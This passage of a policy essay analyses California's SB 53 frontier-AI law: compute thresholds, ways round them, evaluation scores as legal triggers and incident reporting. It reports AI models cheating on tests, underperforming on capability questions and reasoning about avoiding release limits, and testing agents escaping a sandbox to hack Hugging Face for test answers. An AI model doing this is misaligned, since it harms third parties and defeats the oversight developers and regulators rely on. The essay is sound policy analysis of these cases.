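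Dean Ball gave a more striking comparison in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early Hyperdimensional essay. A Cohere model outperformed the original GPT-4, then a year old, with about one eighteenth of the parameters. It is hard to estimate g from this, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. A model with one eighteenth of the parameters, trained on eighteen times as much text, would have used the same amount of compute.

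Uncertainty about g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, makes it hard to know how fast to lower the threshold. To keep covering the same level of ability, a legislature would have to cut the threshold tenfold after 25 months if g were 3, but after only 15 months if g were 6. After four years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 16. The compute needed may also fall faster for some abilities than for others, so a threshold that tracked coding ability might not track knowledge of pathogens.

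The opposite error, covering models that are no longer at the frontier, is also growing. No model on the market had used 10^26 operations when the executive order set that threshold. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first in February 2025. Maldonado reports a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, nearly doubling every year. Most of those 200 would be well behind the frontier.

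The projection counts models, while SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies in the upper revenue tier. Two hundred models might come from thirty developers, many of them in the lower tier. Maldonado calls the unnecessary duties a "compliance tax" and adds that a law meant for exceptional models becomes less targeted as it covers ordinary ones.

These two errors call for opposite corrections. A legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover every model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2023, but keep raising it to cover only the handful of leading models. The right correction depends on which danger legislators fear. If they fear that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, any model that can do so matters, even if fifty others are better. If they fear abilities that nobody has seen before, the leading models matter most. SB 53 directs the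 Department of Technology to keep the definition "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold, although that would leave out still more models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2025.

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already tried to regulate a dangerous technology with a computing threshold. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers to countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The rules defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the threshold rose repeatedly:

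| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 | 1.6, 1.4 and 3.0 |

The threshold rose about 436-fold in nine years, nearly doubling each year. The Clinton administration kept raising it because foreign manufacturers were selling increasingly fast computers. Under the old limits, American companies lost sales, while the countries the controls targeted could buy similar computers elsewhere.

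The metric itself then failed because, by the late 1990s, engineers could link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Each computer could be well below the threshold, so anyone with enough of them could build a system that exceeded it, and no new threshold would have fixed this. The government nevertheless kept MTOPS until it switched to Weighted TeraFLOPS in 2006, so for nearly seven years the controls relied on a measure that had little to do with their purpose.

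State legislators could repeat either mistake. If 10^26 is too high or too low, they can change it. But SB 53 applies its threshold to each model separately, just as MTOPS rated each machine separately. If developers can get dangerous abilities by combining small models, or by copying a large one with little compute, a new compute threshold will help no more than the last few MTOPS revisions did.

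### Ways around the threshold

Chip manufacturers have designed products to fit a numerical limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to meet the new limits and sold the modified versions there as the A800 and H800. This was legal until Commerce extended its controls to those chips a year later. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit again, she would control it "the very next day."

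Avoidance of SB 53 would be harder to recognise, because developers already have commercial reasons to use most of the techniques that might achieve it. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's behaviour with far less computing. The statute, in AGORA's copy, counts the original training run and any later changes that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". If a developer prunes a model by deleting its less useful parameters, the result is a changed version of an existing model and keeps the original's full compute count. A distilled model is usually a new network with its own short training run, so the larger model's compute probably doesn't count towards its total.

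If a company distils a model trained with 3×10^26 operations into one that takes 5×10^24, it is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, but it does not owe a transparency report for the smaller one. A rival that makes the same small model using answers bought from the large one is not a frontier developer at all. New York dropped its own coverage of distilled models in March 2026. Maldonado lists distillation among the weaknesses of compute thresholds but does not name any company that used it to escape a law. Small models are also cheaper to run, so companies have a reason to make them regardless of the law.

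SB 53 does not count the computing a model uses to answer questions either. Newer "reasoning" models write long passages of intermediate text before they answer, which can make up for a smaller training run. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs 2×10^16 operations to produce 50,000 tokens of reasoning. It could answer five billion questions this way before the total reached 10^26, and none of that computing would count. The Act does count computing for reinforcement learning, which should include the trial answers a model produces during that stage. A company could still train a model with 6×10^25 operations, let it reason at length, and perhaps match a covered rival trained with twice as much. Developers adopted reasoning because it improves results, so these models are weak evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold.

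A company cannot easily escape SB 53's revenue test by splitting itself up, because the law combines the revenue of all companies under common control. A developer with $900 million in sales, for example, would gain nothing by dividing them between two subsidiaries. However, a large technology company that owned 30 percent of a laboratory without controlling it would not be an affiliate, so its revenue would not count.

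The compute test is easier to avoid because the definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates. One subsidiary might use 6×10^25 operations for the main training run, and another might use 6×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model would pass the threshold, but neither subsidiary would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might well treat the parent company as the developer, though a lawyer could use the wording to argue otherwise.

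Developers can also divide work between models. A developer could train five specialised models with 4×10^25 operations each and use a program to send each question to the most suitable one. Training them would take 2×10^26 operations in total, but none of them would be a frontier model. Ball's essay describes how Sakana AI, a Japanese company, merged open-source models into a new one that scored better on benchmarks than the originals and needed very little extra computing. If a developer merged two models that took 7×10^25 operations each, it is unclear under SB 53 whether the merged model would count as 1.4×10^26.

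Companies might also avoid the threshold by fine-tuning somebody else's model, because the Act leaves unclear whether the original developer's computing counts toward their total. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, finds a problem with either reading. If the original developer's computing counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large enough version of Qwen, a Chinese open model, for customer service. If it does not, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer nearly frontier-level abilities with little oversight. As a compromise, Lawfare proposes counting all the computing that went into the model but narrowing the definition of a frontier developer.

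The simplest way to avoid the threshold is to stop just below it, since SB 53 does not cover a developer that plans from the beginning to use 9×10^25 operations. If g is 3, using 10 percent less computing sets a developer back only about five weeks, while staying at a tenth of a rival's computing sets it back about two years. Stopping short could therefore appeal to a company that is near the threshold anyway, but hardly to one competing for the lead.

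Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, warn that developers may move their computing to places with weaker laws. This danger is greater for a law tied to the location of a data centre than for SB 53, which counts operations wherever they take place. A company that sells its model in California would probably gain nothing by training it abroad.

### Compute as a first filter

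Ball's main objection is that a compute threshold gives AI companies another reason to improve efficiency, which makes the threshold less accurate. They already want to use less compute because it is expensive. Banks, by contrast, generally still want to grow, even though American banking law distorts their behaviour by imposing stricter rules on larger banks.

The more burdensome a law is, the more reason developers have to stay under its compute threshold. A developer that halves a $139 million training bill saves about $70 million. Avoiding a basic transparency report saves far less, so SB 53 probably adds little to small developers' existing incentive to use less compute. Ball's argument would have been stronger against SB 1047, whose duties were much heavier.

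Ball also argued that legislators had no good way to keep a threshold current. If they raised it with the frontier, they would regulate only the largest companies, which in his view already took safety seriously, while smaller companies soon reached the same abilities with less computing. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry. He preferred to adapt existing laws and develop voluntary technical standards, though he accepted that reporting requirements might use a compute threshold. California's legislators were less confident about voluntary practice, writing in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had published safety frameworks but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public.

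Frazier and Reddie dispute the link between capability and risk. They compare careful drivers taking large Ford pickups through a city at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous despite their weaker engines. For AI, they would look at a model's training data and intended use. A model trained on medical literature from North American hospitals might make serious mistakes with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, however much compute was used to train it.

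That is a good argument about medical software, but SB 53 addresses a different kind of harm. Frazier and Reddie's examples include bias, invented facts and unreliable advice, which legislators can regulate through laws on how people use AI. A catastrophe may come from a use the developer never intended, which a disclosure of "intended use" would not reveal. Their objection is harder to answer for the virus model, because its training data would have been a much better warning than the amount of compute.

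Pistillo and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure. They propose using it as a filter to select models for further scrutiny, such as testing, with a way to update the threshold. Frazier and Reddie nearly agree, since they would let compute trigger closer examination of a model's data and uses. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the law should depend on the filter.

When a compute threshold serves only as a first filter, covering too many models is easier to tolerate, because further scrutiny can show that a large model is harmless. But nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A legislature that wants to rely on later scrutiny should therefore set the threshold low and keep the first duties light. SB 53 keeps them light for smaller developers, but unlike the EU AI Act, it gives developers no way to leave the law's coverage by showing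 that their model is harmless.

### Who may change the number

The argument for a filter also depends on somebody keeping it up to date. Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations every year from 2027 to update the definition of a covered model, according to a digest of the bill reproduced by LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations.

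The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft by Newsom's expert group, claimed that the final SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. This was true of the $100 million cost floor, but the bill's digest contradicts the claim for the rest of the definition. The institute was more accurate about later bills, warning that updating provisions would probably disappear from California's AI legislation unless somebody championed them.

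An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The Department of Technology now sends the legislature a yearly recommendation instead. Under the Act, only the legislature can change the definition of who is covered, contrary to the assumption in Lawfare's article that the department can update it.

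This arrangement gives developers some protection, because an official cannot extend the law to them without a vote, but it also causes delay. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, it might take effect in January 2028, more than four years after the executive order chose the old one. At g = 3, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen almost a hundredfold by then. By comparison, the Commerce Department took a year to respond to Nvidia's modified chips, then waived the usual 30-day wait and put its new rule into force less than a week after announcing it.

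A more recent federal scheme specifies no amount of training compute. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes a Trump administration executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. The director can respond quickly to new techniques, but a company cannot tell from the order whether its next model will be covered.

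Yearly advice could still be useful if the California Department of Technology takes it seriously. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality, though many experts still recommend them. On its web page about the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited anyone to comment on the three main definitions before 1 June 2026. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The register showed none in August, and the department does not appear to have published any by early December.

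Because the Act favours tests that are simple, predictable and verifiable, the department may keep compute as the measure. Newsom's 2025 expert group preferred a combination of factors. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* lists these as capabilities such as benchmark scores, effects such as the number of commercial users, and levels of risk. A developer knows none of these before training. The department will therefore find it easier to recommend a new compute threshold than to replace compute, even if the real problem is using compute as the measure.

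A second panel of experts advised Newsom on AI legislation in November 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. None of the proposals listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) would change the 10^26 threshold. One would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could then learn about some of the computing that SB 53 leaves out. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

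## Evaluation results as legal triggers

A law's requirements could depend on tests of a model's abilities rather than on estimates based on its training compute. For example, legislators might forbid the release of any model that solves more than 70 percent of a set of hacking exercises until its developer adds certain safeguards. Such a law could cover a cheap, specialised model as easily as an expensive one, and a company could not avoid it by distilling a dangerous model into a smaller one that scored just as well. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois names a test or sets a score.

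SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own thresholds and safeguards. In the text that AGORA reproduces, each developer must follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses "thresholds" for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards in response. A company's thresholds therefore bind only that company. Two developers could set different thresholds for the same danger, and one would then break the law by releasing a model that the other could legally release.

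### How private thresholds became binding

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments to SB 53 under which the state would have learned whenever a model first reached one of its developer's thresholds. Committee staff noted that companies already used thresholds to describe danger. Google, for example, wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. Staff argued that if developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the companies' reports.

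| | July 2025 amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the framework | The thresholds, how the developer will assess them, and what it will do when a model reaches each one | How the developer approaches defining and assessing thresholds and applying safeguards |
| When a model first reaches a threshold | The developer reports it to the Attorney General within 15 days as a critical safety incident | No separate report |
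| Report on releasing a model | States whether the model has reached a threshold and what the developer did | Summarises the risk assessments, their results and other steps taken under the framework |
| Duty to follow the framework | "Write, implement" and publish | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The legislature made the developer's duty clearer but gave up an early warning. "Implement" might have been enough to make a company follow its own document, but "comply with" leaves little room for argument. The July version would have required a report even if the developer never released the model. Under the enacted law, the Attorney General has to discover that a model reached a threshold and that the company then failed to do what it had promised.

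### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The accusation rests on one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row covers models with "High" cybersecurity capability, which remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It requires protections against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these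 protections in place.

OpenAI had answered this point in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and wrote that it had meant to require the protections only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

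The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, but in the column describing the risk. This gives OpenAI a reasonable argument, because a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk described beside it. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, interpreted High cybersecurity capability as triggering the misalignment safeguards, but left room for doubt by adding "probably".

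The critics' reading still seems the more natural one. OpenAI made the safeguard conditional on large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as a condition too. Another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity row adds little. But the other table lists only "potential" responses, and a court might not give it much weight. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

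If the safeguards were necessary, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. It reviewed its employees' use of the model only afterwards, and it conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be enough for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. The case would therefore depend almost entirely on what the framework meant.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies, yet it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. According to the same system card, the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy" in hacking exercises, and American government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of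 hours. If OpenAI had used its "cannot rule out" standard for autonomy, it might have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading.

A strict judgment against OpenAI could discourage caution, though. The company put the model in the High category as a precaution. If doing so exposes a developer to a lawsuit, other developers may wait for definitive evidence before classifying a model as High.

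In a case like this, the Attorney General could claim under SB 53 that the company did not comply with its framework, or that it made a materially false statement about complying. The Act excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but its text has no such exception to the duty to comply. An honest misreading might therefore excuse OpenAI's public claim of compliance without excusing the failure to comply. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, and a judge might do the same with a safety framework, but the Act does not address this.

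A court might also have to decide which of a developer's safety documents is its legal framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses figures close to those in SB 53, 50 deaths and $1 billion. A developer could argue that the promise it broke was in a document other than its legal framework.

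The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. In August a group of states wrote to the company about possible violations of the law, but their letter, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), concerned a later breach.

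### Changing the promise

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when it likes, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one cell of a table before the release.

Anthropic made a much larger change that month. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy may or may not have been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, but the Act would allow a developer to make the same change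 to its framework. The developer would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it would not need anyone's approval. Read literally, the Act lets a developer change its framework just before a release and publish the justification up to 30 days later.

Companies also have a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises a particular safeguard at a particular score can later be accused of breaking that promise, which is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate measures". The July 2025 bill required safety protocols to describe their contents "in specific detail", but the enacted duty omits those words. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that developers are writing the standards others use to grade them. Publication does give employees, reporters and rival companies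 a chance to notice when a promise gets weaker, though how much that restrains a company depends on how much it minds the criticism.

### Scores that depend on the test

Writing the triggering score into a statute would solve the drafting problem because developers could not edit it, but a model's result would still depend on how someone ran the test.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It gives the model tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because of how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in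 the test instead of doing the task. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure or a success, or discard it, and the choice affects where the curve crosses 50 percent.

A law might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours. Depending on the scoring method, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold at 11.3 hours or above it at 71 or 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. The scoring method would therefore matter more than the exact threshold. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, well below the 40-hour threshold.

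Legislators could specify how to score cheating, but both obvious rules have problems. If cheating counts as failure, a model that is good at evading instructions gets a lower score, even though it may be the model regulators should worry about most. If cheating counts as success, a model may get credit for a long task that it cannot do. Under either rule, someone also has to decide what counts as cheating, so the test still depends on the kind of judgment it was supposed to avoid.

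A model's score can also vary with the software around it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for the model on 3 September. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that a model has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 percent with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available as it works. A legal threshold of 80 percent would have covered the model only under the second set-up.

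ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the like-for-like comparison between companies. A safety law probably needs the higher figure, because people who misuse a model will use the best tools they can get. A developer facing expensive duties would argue for testing with the standard software.

Similar problems appear in the tests that led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI associates with a public test called CVE-Bench. The newer model scored 90 percent on that test and the older one 87. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. Even if every attempt were independent, chance alone would typically move each score by about 3 points. OpenAI had other evidence and left the final decision to its leaders and an internal advisory group. A statute with a cut-off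 between 87 and 90, however, would have treated the two models differently because of a gap that may have been luck.

In another of OpenAI's tests, the model attacks simulated computer networks and passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If it has probability p of succeeding each time, its chance of passing with k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. A law that set a pass mark without fixing the number of attempts would leave the outcome largely to whoever ran the test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80 percent. In one of the other three, it first reached its goal by a route the testers had not intended, then failed after they closed that route. Counting the unintended success would have raised the result to 87 percent.

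Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model, which solved most of the company's network attack simulation challenges but none in another set that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. If the law had used that second set as its trigger, a model that met all of OpenAI's internal thresholds for High would have scored zero.

### Reasons to test less

When a bad test result triggers legal duties, a developer can avoid them by not running the test. Suppose crossing a threshold would cost a company $20 million in safeguards and delay, and the company thinks its model has a 40 percent chance of crossing it. If it cared only about this cost, skipping the test would save it $8 million on average, plus the price of the test. SB 53 partly prevents this because a company would be in breach if it skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but the company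 decides how many tests to promise.

Real companies have reasons to test anyway. They need to know what they are selling, and an undetected danger could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI ran three sets of hacking tests on GPT-5.3-Codex and, when doubt remained about the model's hacking ability, chose the cautious conclusion. But it expected that decision to bring only the safeguards it had already planned, and it might have decided differently if the legal consequences had been heavier.

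A developer trying to stay below a legal limit could also run every test under conditions that keep the score low, such as few attempts, little computing power or weak tools. It might lower the score further by counting refusals as failures. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave only a limited answer to 30 percent of the questions in one biology test. A model that answered 60 percent of the questions correctly and refused 30 percent would score 60 percent if refusals counted as failures and 90 percent if they counted as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes when it checks its thresholds, so that refusals don't hide a model's abilities.

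The model itself may distort the result. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers planned that deception, but a model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently without anyone intending it. Apollo Research, which examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes underperformed on questions about its abilities, and that in some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo found little deceptive behaviour overall, so this is no reason to discard most test results. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

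OpenAI's framework calls for addressing such underperformance with a testing method that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability. This practice is sensible for safety but would fit awkwardly in a fixed legal test, because two honest experts could make quite different estimates.

### Testing duties and outside auditors

A legislature could require tests without attaching a penalty to any particular score. It might list the dangers that every large developer must test for, require the best available tools and a minimum number of attempts, and make the developer publish every result and how it handled refusals and cheating. Companies could then no longer gain by avoiding a test. The law could also make OpenAI's approach to hacking the general default, so a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability must act as if the model has it. This would remove much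 of the advantage of weak testing, though a cautious company could end up applying safeguards to harmless models.

Any list of tests would become outdated. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends using several measures, having independent reviewers check whether they still work, and giving each major evaluation scheme an expiry date. Expiry would force lawmakers to reconsider a test that no longer works, but it would leave a gap if they didn't agree on a replacement in time. The old duty should therefore probably continue until a new one is ready.

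In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add a minimum duty to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls. Putting this duty in the statute would avoid another argument about what a company meant by its own table. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that the new request might also hold back competitors. That concern is a reason to check how the duty would affect smaller developers, but it does not make monitoring a bad idea.

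Someone still has to check that companies ran the tests and acted on the results. SB 53 gives California officials summaries but no power to test models themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. The legal basis for that verification is currently weaker than the basis for letting companies design their own practices. The paper concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

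Illinois's SB 315 addresses part of this gap by requiring independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have seen information that the Midas Project could not, including how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and what the monitoring recorded. But if auditors visit once a year, they may not review a release until months afterward. A compliance audit also checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that promised little would find it easy to pass.

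California's abandoned audit clause would have gone a little further by requiring auditors to check both whether a developer followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. Such an auditor might have questioned OpenAI's table before anyone relied on it. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 because the profession was immature, with few agreed standards and limited access to models. Illinois's audits are due to start two years earlier, which leaves auditors less time to solve these problems.

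Two other California proposals concerned outside verifiers. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow conduct rules. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. These expert organisations could have updated their tests much faster than a legislature can. But developers would have been their customers, and a certifier with strict tests might have lost business to one with easier tests. The main safeguard against this would have been the Attorney General's approval, which would have required a state office able to tell a demanding test from an easy one. A register like AB 1405's would make misconduct by auditors easier to trace, but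 an honest auditor would still have to decide which of METR's three figures to use.

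## Incident reports as triggers, and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

A duty to report an incident begins only after something has gone wrong, so nobody has to predict a model's danger from its computing power or test scores. But it can still be hard to define which incidents must be reported. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report.

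### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The copy of SB 53's definitions on Counsel Stack, a legal research website, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Actual harm, presumably on the scale that defines a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
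| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would count as a critical safety incident only once someone died or was hurt as a result.

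According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill narrowed the categories for stolen weights and loss of control to events that cause death or bodily injury. The enacted law's whistleblower chapter still has a slightly broader definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads to property loss or damage (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*).

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's SB 53 does. A developer whose model weights were quietly stolen would therefore have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

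### Deadlines and contents

The laws differ more in their deadlines. SB 1047 would have set a shorter one than SB 53 does.

| Law | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 72 hours | learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| SB 53, in general | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that a critical safety incident poses this risk |
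| RAISE Act | 72 hours | learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred |

The event that starts the clock can matter more than the length of the deadline. Suppose a monitoring system flags strange activity on 1 June, and an engineer confirms on 20 June that a model caused a reportable incident. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 June and had until 5 July to report it. Under New York's law, the report was due on 4 June if the first alert was clear enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. SB 53 also gives more time to a developer with poor monitoring, and it doesn't require a developer to report an incident it never discovers.

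California's 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require actual harm. If a model escaped its developer's control and began interfering with hospital equipment, the developer would not have to warn anyone under this clause before the first injury, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that met the fourth definition.

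The reports can be very short. The reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the victim, explain how it discovered the incident or say whether the danger is over. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

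Having to give reasons probably discourages companies from reporting deception by their models. A company unsure whether an event qualified might want to report it to be safe. But it would have to explain in writing why its own model had demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and most lawyers would not want a client to make that statement.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco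 news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November.

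If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the day before its announcement, SB 53 would have given it until 4 August to report. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI's voluntary announcement therefore came before both deadlines, unless earlier warning signs had already started the 72-hour period. A reporting duty matters more when a company would prefer not to disclose an incident.

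Several other incidents became public in 2026. KQED reports that a day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Engadget reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local, which adds that SB 53 did not cover that incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI later told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

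### Deception, evaluation and increased risk

The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI therefore had to report it only if it met every condition of the deception category.

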